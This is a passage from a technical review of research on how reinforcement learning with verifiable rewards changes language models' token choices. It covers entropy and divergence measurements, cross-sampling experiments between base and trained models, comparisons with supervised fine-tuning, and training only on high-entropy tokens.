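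Wang and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly preserves the base model's pattern of uncertainty and adjusts the positions where entropy is already high. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO and used the final model to generate 16 responses to every question in six mathematics benchmarks. They computed the entropy at each position in these responses with the base model and with checkpoints from across the run, and compared which positions were in the top 20% by entropy under each model.

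The base model and the final model shared 86.67% of their high-entropy positions, meaning the top 20% by entropy. Two unrelated sets of that size would share about 20%. About 2.7% of all positions left the high-entropy set during training, and an equal number entered it. The overlap with the base model fell unevenly, from 93.04% at step 160 to 93.03% at step 800 and 87.45% at step 864.

Much of this agreement may come from the text rather than from anything particular to RLVR. A competent language model usually has low entropy in the middle of a word and higher entropy at the start of a sentence, so two unrelated models would also share many high-entropy positions. The overlap between two different base models on the same text would be a useful comparison.

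Wang and colleagues also measured how much entropy changed during training. They sorted positions by their entropy in the base model, divided them into groups of 5%, and averaged the change within each group. Entropy rose more at positions where it started higher. Their run used clip-higher, so these results may not hold for runs in which policy entropy collapses.

They also plotted the percentiles of the entropy distribution over the course of training. They write that the fluctuations get steadily smaller from the 0th percentile to the 100th, which would mean that the lowest entropies vary the most, but then they conclude the opposite, that training mainly adjusts high-entropy tokens. Both statements could be true if the first is about proportional changes and the second about absolute ones, since an increase from 0.001 to 0.002 nats doubles the entropy but is tiny in absolute terms. The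 passage doesn't make that distinction, and it may simply have the direction reversed. Either way, the averages by group are better support for their claim.

Even if that ambiguity were resolved, a change in entropy would be a weak measure of what training did, because entropy stays the same when two tokens swap probabilities, as "so" and "but" did in the earlier example. Jensen–Shannon divergence detects the swap but doesn't show which token gained probability.

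*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also by the Qwen Pilot Team, uses a measure that does:

$$\Delta\log p(y_t)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A positive value means that training made the token $y_t$ more probable. On AIME 2024, the team found a tail of positive values in the trained models' responses and a tail of negative values in the base models' responses, while the histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly identical for both. The signs partly follow from the definition, because the average of $\Delta\log p$ over tokens sampled from the trained model is a KL divergence, which can't be negative, and its average over tokens from the base model can't be positive. Still, when the team replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's, $\Delta\log p$ identified useful positions most efficiently,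 followed by KL divergence and then entropy.

*Sparse but Critical* compares divergence with entropy and finds that the positions training left unchanged mostly had low entropy, though some had high entropy. Under SimpleRL, the divergent positions were concentrated where the base model had been uncertain, which fits Wang and colleagues' account. Under DAPO, however, they covered a wide range of entropies, including positions where the base model had been confident.

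These overrides require large shifts in probability. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the second has to rise to about 0.3 before the divergence passes the 0.1 threshold. The two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs indicate that the clip is partly responsible for the overrides. A larger share of the divergent positions had low entropy in the base model when the upper clip was 0.28 than when it was 0.2. The looser clip also left the trained model with higher entropy at the divergent positions.

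Uncertain positions are where one would expect most of the change, because the push on a sampled token shrinks as its probability $p$ rises. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* gives the total size of the gradient on the logits as $2|w|(1-p)$, where $w$ is the advantage multiplied by the probability ratio. For a fixed $w$, averaging over the tokens that the model might sample gives

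$$2|w|\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)=2|w|\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 for a 99–1 choice, so the gradient is about 25 times as large for the even choice on average. At the 99–1 position, half of the total comes from the 1% of samples where the model writes the unlikely token. If that token tends to lead to correct answers, repeated updates can still raise its probability, and a looser clip lets each batch raise it further.

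The team tested whether rare tokens matter by using top-p sampling to exclude them while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. Even a mild filter, with top-p at 0.95, substantially reduced the model's performance. The gradient argument only partly explains the sparsity. All positions share the same weights, so an update from one position also changes predictions at others, and the formula doesn't show by how much.

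### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example responses. The Qwen Pilot Team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1 and measured the result as it had measured the DAPO model. Supervised training changed a much larger share of positions than DAPO did and raised divergence throughout the response. The trained model's first choices were also more often outside the base model's top three and more often tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability.

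The divergent positions after supervised fine-tuning were more strongly concentrated at high base entropy than DAPO's were, and the fine-tuned model was much less uncertain at those positions than the base model. So reinforcement learning isn't the only training method that concentrates changes at uncertain positions.

Supervised fine-tuning also moved the weights further than reinforcement learning did. In a separate experiment that used the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods, the team added up the absolute changes in all the weights and divided by the sum of the absolute weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-32B, this was 0.00143 with reinforcement learning and 0.00347 with supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference was sevenfold.

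Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had already found a similar contrast. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems, using GRPO for one model and supervised fine-tuning for others. The supervised models learned from correct solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote either with or without its long "thinking" mode. The figures below compare the GRPO model with the supervised model that learned from solutions without thinking. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The rank shift is how far a token's rank differs between the trained model and the base model, averaged over the trained model's responses.

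| Measure | GRPO | Supervised, no thinking |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from base, MATH-500 | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence from base, IFEval | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average rank shift | 0.98 | 10.6 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 87.8% | 77.2% |

The GRPO model changed less but scored higher, so learning less doesn't explain its smaller change. However, an average rank shift can be misleading, because one token that the base model ranked 1,000th counts as much as a thousand tokens that each moved one place.

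Huan and colleagues also give two examples. In the GRPO model's answer to a short word problem about the weights of imaginary objects, 15 tokens had shifted in rank, among them "Now", "define" and "add". The supervised model with thinking had 390 shifted tokens in its answer, including many repetitions of "wait" and "alternatively". For a request to write a resignation email, the counts were 14 and 158. The gap may overstate the difference per token, because these are raw counts and a model that has learned to think at length is likely to write longer answers.

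Neither study isolates the effect of the training method, because in both, reinforcement learning used the model's own responses while supervised fine-tuning used another model's. Imitating another model's text raises the probability of tokens that the base model wouldn't have generated, so the source of the text could explain much of the difference. Supervised training on the base model's own correct responses would help separate the two effects.

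An older study of the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant gives another reason for caution. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned model write its most probable response to each of 1,000 requests, then looked up each token's rank under the base model. On average, 77.7% of the tokens ranked first under the base model and 92.2% ranked in the top three. Many of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The base model would also have chosen most of the tokens that supplied the facts in an answer.

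In two of the three pairs of models tested, the tuned model had gone through supervised fine-tuning alone. The share of tokens outside the base model's top three was similarly low in all three pairs. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently leave most of a base model's choices in place, at least when it teaches a chat style rather than long mathematical reasoning. How sparse the changes are therefore depends on what the model is meant to learn from the examples as well as on the training method.

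### Whose responses should the comparison use?

Most of these measurements compare the models on responses written by the trained model, which can make the models look more alike than they are. Suppose the trained model writes "wait" and checks its work at a point where the base model would have given its answer. Divergence is high at "wait". After that, the base model's input includes the start of a check, and it may continue the check with nearly the same probabilities as the trained model. The comparison then shows one divergent position followed by many with almost no divergence, although the base model would not have written the check on its own.

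This effect can be strong in the chat models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the base and tuned models fell over the course of a response, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's tokens rose, in places approaching 1. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue with a fluent answer. The same effect may partly explain why divergence falls after the start of RLVR responses.

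*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the base model's responses. The researchers had each base model write its most probable answer to the MATH-500 problems and recorded where the trained model ranked a different token first. The entropy ratio compares the base model's average entropy at two sets of positions: those where the trained model's first choice differs but is still among the base model's top five, and those where both models have the same first choice.

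| Base model and training | Changed, new choice in base top five | Changed, new choice outside top five | Entropy ratio | Mean base rank of new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% | 0.02% | 7.6 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 8.3 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 9.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 12.6 | 2.25 |

Reinforcement learning changed the first choice at only about 1–4% of positions. A new first choice can rank no higher than second in the base model, so a mean base rank of 2.14 implies that at least 86% of the replacements were the base model's second choice, and a mean of 2.39 implies at least 61%. Akgül and colleagues write that no replacement came from outside the base model's top five, but their measurements show a few, at most about one in every 830 tokens.

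The high entropy ratios are weaker evidence than they look. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, moving slightly more than one percentage point from the first to the second reverses their order. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, reversing the order takes more than 49 points. Uncertain positions would therefore be overrepresented among changed first choices even if training had shifted every prediction by the same amount. Counting changed first choices also misses large changes that leave the order intact, such as a fall in the top token's probability from 95% to 55%.

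Following the base model instead misses behavior that appears only in the trained model's responses. If the base model never goes back to check its work, its responses contain no checks, so the comparison can't show how the trained model behaves in the middle of one. The two approaches also correspond to different quantities, because the formula for whole responses averages over text from whichever model comes first in the KL divergence.

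*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* compares several pairs of base and trained models, including one trained with DAPO, on responses written by each model. The KL divergence was close to zero at most positions in both sets of responses, so the sparsity isn't an artefact of using the trained model's responses.

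## Do the few changed tokens produce the gain in accuracy?

The gain in accuracy might come from the divergent positions, or those positions might mostly reflect changes in style that accompanied it. Measuring divergence can't distinguish between these possibilities, so *Sparse but Critical* includes an experiment called cross-sampling. One model, base or trained, writes the response, and the other chooses the token only where their predictions clearly differ.

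### How cross-sampling works

One model, the primary policy, writes by default. The other, the intervention policy, steps in under a fixed rule:

1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the intervention model samples the next token. Otherwise the primary model does.
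3. The new token joins the text, and both models continue from it.
4. After $k$ interventions, the primary model finishes the response alone.

The intervention budget is $k$. For each value of $k$, the team let the primary model complete the response and scored the answer, then returned to the unfinished text and continued intervening. They sampled 32 responses per problem with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

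Forward cross-sampling generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's choices at positions where the two models diverge. This tests whether those choices are sufficient for the gain in accuracy. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the models' roles to test whether the trained model's choices are necessary for the gain.

Either test alone could be misleading. If training had also made thousands of tiny changes that were enough to produce the gain by themselves, the forward test would still succeed, but the trained model would keep its accuracy in the reverse test. If accuracy collapses in the reverse test, the cause might only be that switching between models disrupts the reasoning. That is unlikely, because the same kind of switching raises accuracy in the forward test.

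The results for Qwen2.5-32B show the number of swaps needed to reach roughly the other model's accuracy:

| Test and trained model | Primary model | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.86%) | 8.23% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5%) | 25.52% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.23% | above 44% |
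| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 (4.73%) | 12.71% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 (6.47%) | 4.8% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | below 4.5% |

In every row, accuracy followed the model that chose the tokens at divergent positions, even though the other model wrote about 90% or more of the text.

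The counts leave out swaps in which both models had picked the same token. In the first row, the trained model intervened about 75 times per response and changed the token in 38 of those cases. Some of those 38 differences come from random sampling, since two copies of the same model would pick different tokens half the time when two tokens are equally likely.

Accuracy changed gradually in both directions as more swaps were allowed, and the first few swaps already made a measurable difference. The team infers that the gains accumulate over many decision points. But average accuracy would also change gradually if a single token decided whether each response was correct, at a different place each time. The procedure also makes its swaps in order from the start of the response, so the curve can't show whether the tenth swap would help without the first nine.

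On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base model and SimpleRL scored above 14%, while SimpleRL alone scored 12.71%. The team suggests that the mixture may avoid some of SimpleRL's failures. With 30 problems and 32 responses to each, the gap between 12.71% and 14% is about 12 correct answers out of 960, so it could easily be noise.

### How much of the recovery is built in?

With an unlimited budget, the forward mixture uses the trained model's predictions wherever the two models differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Everywhere else it uses the base model's, which are within $\varepsilon$ of the trained model's. The mixture is therefore an approximate copy of the trained model, and it becomes an exact copy as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. The appendix proves a bound for a version of the rule that uses KL divergence:

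$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{int}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

$P_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixture's distribution over whole responses, $P_{\text{int}}$ is the intervention model's, and $N_0$ is the number of positions without an intervention. In the reverse direction, the intervention model is the base model, so the mixture approximates the base model instead.

A low enough threshold would thus guarantee both results, but the experiment also shows how much one can leave out. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats. Even at 0.03, training could have shifted a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 69–31 without triggering an intervention. Such differences add up over a long response, but they evidently contributed little to accuracy.

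The threshold varied with the model, the test and the direction of cross-sampling. Forward cross-sampling also recovered the trained model's accuracy for Mistral-Small-24B, but with a threshold of only 0.002 nats. Even a shift in probabilities from 50–50 to 57–43 exceeds that. The result is less informative because such a low threshold excludes little of the difference between the two models.

Akgül and colleagues ran a version in which both models always chose their most probable token, and the trained model's token was used wherever the two differed. This procedure reproduces the trained model's response word for word, so the mixture necessarily matched the trained model's accuracy on all four pairs of models. The experiment shows how few tokens differ along that response, but it can't test whether smaller changes elsewhere matter.

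Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, relied more on the base model. They inserted the trained model's top choice only where it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model at temperature 0.6 everywhere else. When both models ranked the same token first, they still sampled from the base model, even if it gave that token a much lower probability than the trained model did.

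On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base had an accuracy of 10.00%, and a GRPO-trained version of it had an accuracy of 19.32%. A mixture of the two, which took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model, reached 18.44%. It recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, mixtures from three pairs of models, including one pair based on Llama-3.2-3B, recovered between 86.5% and 106.6% of the gain.

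This experiment also gives better evidence that a mixture can beat the trained model, although only with many attempts per problem. With 256 samples per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, a lead of 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). The base model solved 61.6%, but the confidence interval for the mixture's lead over it included zero.

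For comparison, Zhang and colleagues randomly chose one model to write each whole response, with a 92% chance of choosing the trained model. This matched the token-level mixture's pass@1 but solved only 61.45% of problems with 256 samples. The mixture's advantage therefore comes from combining the models within a response. Each attempt with the mixture takes more compute, though, because both models have to run at every position.

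### Could the base model find the positions by itself?

In all these experiments, the trained model processes the text at every position, including the 90% or more where it changes nothing. It determines both where to intervene and what to write. Even if a base model were allowed 38 corrections, it couldn't identify where to make them without the trained model.

*Sparse but Critical* includes a control that replaces tokens at random positions, for DAPO on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose slowly with the number of replacements. We would expect this from sparsity alone, because most random replacements have nothing to correct. The counts also include swaps that left the token unchanged, so a stricter control would match the number of tokens that actually changed. If changes at low-divergence positions then did little for accuracy, that would show that location matters, not just the number of edits.

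Choosing positions by entropy is a more demanding test because the base model can compute its entropy without the trained model. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagreed. This affected 1.2–8.3% of tokens. With these insertions, Qwen2.5-7B matched the accuracy of its GRPO-trained version and came close to that of its PPO-trained version. The other two pairs of models showed substantial but incomplete gains. So the base model's uncertainty can identify many of the positions where the trained model's token helps, although the trained model still supplied every inserted token.

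Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by measuring how well the base model's confidence predicts where training changed the model most. They marked the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence in the base model's AIME responses. In about 95% of pairs of one marked and one unmarked position, the marked one had higher entropy. A classifier that combined entropy with five other features did slightly better, but when it caught 90% of the marked positions, 38–46% of the positions it flagged were false alarms.

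### Does it matter which token goes in?

Akgül and colleagues also tried a random alternative from the base model's 20 most likely tokens at the positions where their trained model's choice differed from the base model's. Accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. But the twentieth most likely token can be a poor continuation, so this control mainly shows that arbitrary edits don't help.

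Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the trained model's rule for finding disagreements but inserting the base model's most likely token. This distinguishes the benefit of using the trained model's choice from the benefit of taking a likely token instead of sampling. They also tested the first word separately, because every response from the mixture began with "Alright".

| Condition, 120 AIME problems | Accuracy |
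|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright, I" | 11.61% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.74% |
| Trained model's top choice at disagreements | 18.44% |
| Trained model | 19.32% |

The first word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Using the base model's top choice at later points where the two models disagreed added 1.5 points, and using the trained model's choice instead added another 3.7. These steps can interact, so they aren't independent shares of the gain, but the 3.7-point increase is the clearest evidence that the trained model's particular choices matter.

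The effect of the opening is harder to interpret. "Alright" replaced "Assistant" in 43% of responses, which suggests that the base model was often continuing the chat format instead of starting on the problem, and part of the improvement may come from fixing that. Extending the opening to "Alright, I" cut the improvement to 1.6 points, and the base model's accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, so the 35% is a rough estimate.

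### Meaning or wording?

Many of the swapped tokens look interchangeable to a human reader, but the Qwen Pilot Team concludes that substituting one locally equivalent token for another can change the direction of a model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues sorted 9,099 replacements by type, taken from 38 correct responses by the mixture to the 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, 12% were changes in mathematical formatting, and 2.2% were numbers. Opening and pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%. Across all the mixture's responses, "Perhaps" became "Maybe" 1,309 times, and "So" became "Wait" 872 times.

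Some swaps clearly changed the argument. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, and the mixture counted 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, or 118 in total. The base model's top choice was then to start a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". After that word, the mixture checked whether the families overlapped, with the base model writing most of the check. It found that they share the pair (0, 0) and gave the correct answer of 117.

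In another problem, about a rhombus, the trained model's "Wait" led to a passage questioning whether the diagonals had to lie along the axes. They don't have to, but the rest of the response kept that assumption and gave a wrong answer.

At least for the word "Wait", timing evidently matters, because inserting it by a simple rule made the base model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two such rules. Forcing "Wait" whenever the model began a new section right after a formula cut accuracy from 10.00% to 4.48%. When they instead forced it whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens, accuracy fell to 6.25%. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model itself writes "Wait" almost six times per response.

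The large share of rewordings has two possible explanations. Most of them could be irrelevant, with a few meaningful swaps producing the gain in accuracy. Or the rewordings could contribute together, by keeping the text in a style that the base model continues with longer and more careful reasoning. Response length gives some support to the second explanation. The mixture's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Zhang and colleagues didn't hold length fixed, so they can't separate the effect of better choices from that of longer responses.

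A direct test would replace the trained model's token with a synonym, such as "Perhaps" for "Maybe", and leave the other swaps in place. If accuracy did not fall, the tokens' meaning would explain more of the effect than their exact wording. Zhang and colleagues tried random candidates from the base model on a few very hard problems. These produced 0 correct responses out of 480, compared with 3 out of 480 for the trained model's tokens, which is too few correct responses to support a conclusion.

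### Guiding the base model in other ways

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reviews systems in which a stronger model helps a weaker one at a few difficult steps, and concludes that such sparse help can narrow the gap between them. This agrees with the cross-sampling results, but a stronger model may also supply knowledge the weaker one lacks, so a base model and its RLVR-trained version are a cleaner comparison.

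Other experiments change the base model's internal activations instead of its tokens. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the base model writes the text while a reasoning model's activations determine which behaviour to encourage, such as checking a result. The experimenters encourage it by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with that behaviour. With QwQ-32B as the reasoning model, this method recovered only about 20% of the accuracy gap between the two models. QwQ-32B had supervised training on reasoning examples before its reinforcement learning, so the gap includes the effects of both kinds of training.

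*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a more negative result for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. A steering vector computed from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither that vector nor one from the reasoning model made the base model backtrack. Yet a base model can carry out a check after another model has written "Wait", as the problem with the integer pairs shows. Continuing from a written cue seems easier for a base model than starting the behaviour in response to steering.

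The remaining methods don't use a trained model. *Less is More* (2025) applies classifier-free guidance, which strengthens a prompt's influence on the model's predictions, only at high-entropy positions. Guidance rarely changed low-entropy predictions, but at high-entropy positions it often replaced generic words such as "the" with connectives and reasoning terms. The method can therefore save computation by skipping the low-entropy positions, but these results don't show whether the new words are the right ones.

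*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports accuracy close to GRPO's on mathematics, and sometimes better on tasks outside the training domain, using only the base model. Its method, power sampling, draws whole responses with probabilities proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's original probability for a response. With $\alpha=4$, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The sampler approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each change. If these results held generally, better sampling would be enough to reach this accuracy without help from a trained model.

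Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%. On AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. They used one configuration and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so other settings might do better.

*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) directs power sampling towards high-entropy positions. With models of up to 7 billion parameters, it reports the best or tied-best accuracy in 5 of 9 combinations of model and benchmark, and a speedup of up to 12.6 times over the standard sampler. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on AIME, letting the sampler rewrite only at positions where their classifier predicted a large change from training. Accuracy was 9.84%, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling,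 and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30% to 24%.

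## Is it enough to train on the high-entropy tokens?

Cross-sampling compares two finished models, so it can't show which tokens the algorithm had to learn from during training. Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving most tokens out of the loss. They ran DAPO as usual, except that in each batch they ranked all positions by token entropy and updated the model only on the top 20%:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i|o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau]\;\ell_{i,t}\right]$$

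Here $H_{i,t}$ is the token entropy, $\tau$ is the entropy threshold for the top 20% of tokens in the batch, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the clipped term from GRPO without the KL penalty. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The other 80% of tokens remain as context but contribute no gradient of their own.

### Results for three model sizes

Wang and colleagues trained each of three Qwen3 base models twice on the same maths problems, once with all tokens and once with only the 20% that had the highest entropy. They scored each trained model on six maths benchmarks, with 16 responses per question. In the table, the first number is for all tokens and the second is for the top 20%.

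| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.83 → 63.54 (+7.71) | 45.63 → 56.67 (+11.04) | 66.59 → 70.69 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.21 → 50.42 (+5.21) | 38.13 → 42.92 (+4.79) | 61.40 → 64.39 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.33 → 34.58 (+1.25) | 25.42 → 26.25 (+0.83) | 53.71 → 54.23 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 32B model gained about two problems on one set and three on the other, and the 14B model gained about one and a half on each. The 8B model gained six correct answers out of 480 on one set and four on the other. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 3.2 points from sampling alone, so the 8B gains are indistinguishable from zero, while the 32B gains are too large to be sampling noise.

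Training runs with identical settings can also end at different scores, but Wang and colleagues give one score per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs. In *Sparse but Critical*, three DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.48% across three benchmarks, with a spread of ±1.35 points. Scores on a single 30-problem exam would probably vary more. The apparent trend towards larger gains in larger models is based on three pairs of runs.

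Wang and colleagues also varied the share of tokens they kept. The 8B model scored about the same with the top 10%, 20% or 50%. The two larger models were slightly less accurate with 10% than with 20%, and less accurate still with all tokens. Training the 8B model on only the bottom 80% made it much less accurate than training it on all tokens, and Wang and colleagues conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reasoning.

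The 32B models trained on the top 10% or 20% of tokens by entropy also beat the one trained on all tokens on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although the training problems were mathematical. The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B and kept the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. Training on the top 20% again gave a higher AIME 2024 score than training on all tokens, but both versions scored so low that they consider this result less convincing than the Qwen3 results.

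Dropping the low-entropy tokens also made responses longer, by 24% for the 32B model, 61% for the 14B and 37% for the 8B. Policy entropy stayed higher with the top 20% of tokens than with 10%, 50% or all of them until accuracy began to level off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selection helps because it preserves exploration. If so, the gain may come from longer and more varied responses, and another method that produces them might work too. The 8B model's responses grew longer with no clear gain, so length alone isn't enough. But when the team raised the 32B model's length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training, its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.54% to 68.12%.

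### Does the result hold up in other experiments?

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu et al., 2025) includes top-20% training among its baselines. On Qwen3-14B-Base, top-20% training averaged 55.88% over five maths benchmarks, compared with 56.16% for training on all tokens with clip-higher. On Qwen2.5-32B, the averages were 51.49% and 51.48% respectively. A second set of runs used a single update per batch, so clipping had no effect. In those runs, top-20% training beat GRPO by 2.2 points on Qwen2.5-32B and by 0.1 on Qwen3-14B.

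Huang and colleagues didn't reproduce the three-point average gain that Wang and colleagues found for the 14B model. This may be because they capped responses at 8,192 tokens. In the original experiment, the 14B model's AIME responses averaged about 12,000 tokens after top-20% training, so a model that benefits from writing longer responses would have lost much of that benefit under the cap. Huang and colleagues also report each method's best score over the whole run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

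*GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared top-20% training with full training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using both GRPO and DAPO on maths, code and common-sense questions. Top-20% training did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six, with differences ranging from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.0. Each comparison used a single random seed, and because the models were small, the results don't rule out a benefit that appears only in larger models.

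The 20% cutoff wasn't special either, since scores kept rising as training included more tokens. With DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average over five maths benchmarks was 37.93% when training on the top 10% of tokens by entropy, 40.01% with the top 20%, 41.01% with the top 50% and 41.06% with all tokens.

More surprisingly, training on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy raised the score from the base model's 13.03% to 35.81%, compared with 41.06% for full training. That is 81% of the gain from full training, achieved with tokens that supposedly contribute little. Some of this gain may come from learning to finish a solution and present the answer properly, because a base model that scores 13% probably fails on many problems it could solve. Even so, scoring below full training doesn't mean that the low-entropy tokens taught the model nothing.

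### A simpler explanation: the size of the gradient

Training on a fifth of the tokens might match full training simply because the other four-fifths produce little gradient. When the model samples token $i$, the squared length of the gradient on the logits, before the advantage scales it, is

$$(1-p_i)^2+\sum_{j\ne i}p_j^2$$

Averaged over the tokens the model might sample, this gives $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, the same expression as in the earlier comparison of confident and uncertain positions. It equals 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens and about 0.02 for a 99–1 choice. Suppose 20 of every 100 positions are even choices and the other 80 are 99–1 choices, all with the same advantage. If the gradients from different positions point in unrelated directions, their squared lengths add up. The uncertain positions then contribute 10 and the confident ones 1.6, so dropping the confident 80% removes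 only 14% of the total squared length.

Real responses also contain positions with intermediate entropy. In Wang and colleagues' sample from Qwen3-8B, about 30% of positions had an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 85% and 15% has an entropy of 0.42 nats and contributes about 0.26 units. If all 30 intermediate positions in a set of 100 were like this, they would add 7.7 units to the 10 from the top 20%. Training on only the bottom 80% therefore still leaves a good deal of gradient, which may be why Lv and colleagues' model could learn from those tokens.

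The size of the gradient can explain why training on the highest-entropy 20% of tokens often roughly matches full training, but not why it beat full training by 11 points on the 32B model. If that gain is real, something else must account for it, such as the higher entropy and longer responses, or the removal of noise from the dropped tokens that had been interfering with training.

Lv and colleagues prove a more direct link between entropy and gradient size. As the probability of the sampled token approaches 1, the ratio of the logarithm of the gradient's length to the logarithm of the entropy also approaches 1. The ratio converges slowly and is still about 1.5 when the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%. But when they computed gradients with respect to the model's weights partway through a DAPO run, gradient size plotted against entropy fell roughly along a straight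 line on logarithmic axes.

### The exception: a rare token at a confident position

The proof covers tokens that the model was nearly sure to write. Occasionally it writes the other one:

| Sampled token | Entropy at the position | Squared gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Either token of an even choice | 0.693 nats | 0.5 |
| The likely token of a 99–1 choice | 0.056 nats | 0.0002 |
| The unlikely token of a 99–1 choice | 0.056 nats | 1.96 |

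The unlikely token has nearly four times the squared gradient of a token at an even fork. The model writes it only once in a hundred times, but it accounts for 99% of the average squared gradient of 0.02 at such positions. An entropy rule discards it because the position's entropy is low. In a 4,000-token response with 3,200 such positions, the model would write about 32 such tokens.

Many of these unlikely tokens are probably mistakes, but one could be the correct "3" in the earlier factorization example, where the model gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.99. That "3" has one of the largest gradients in the batch and is what the model needs to learn, but training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy would ignore it.

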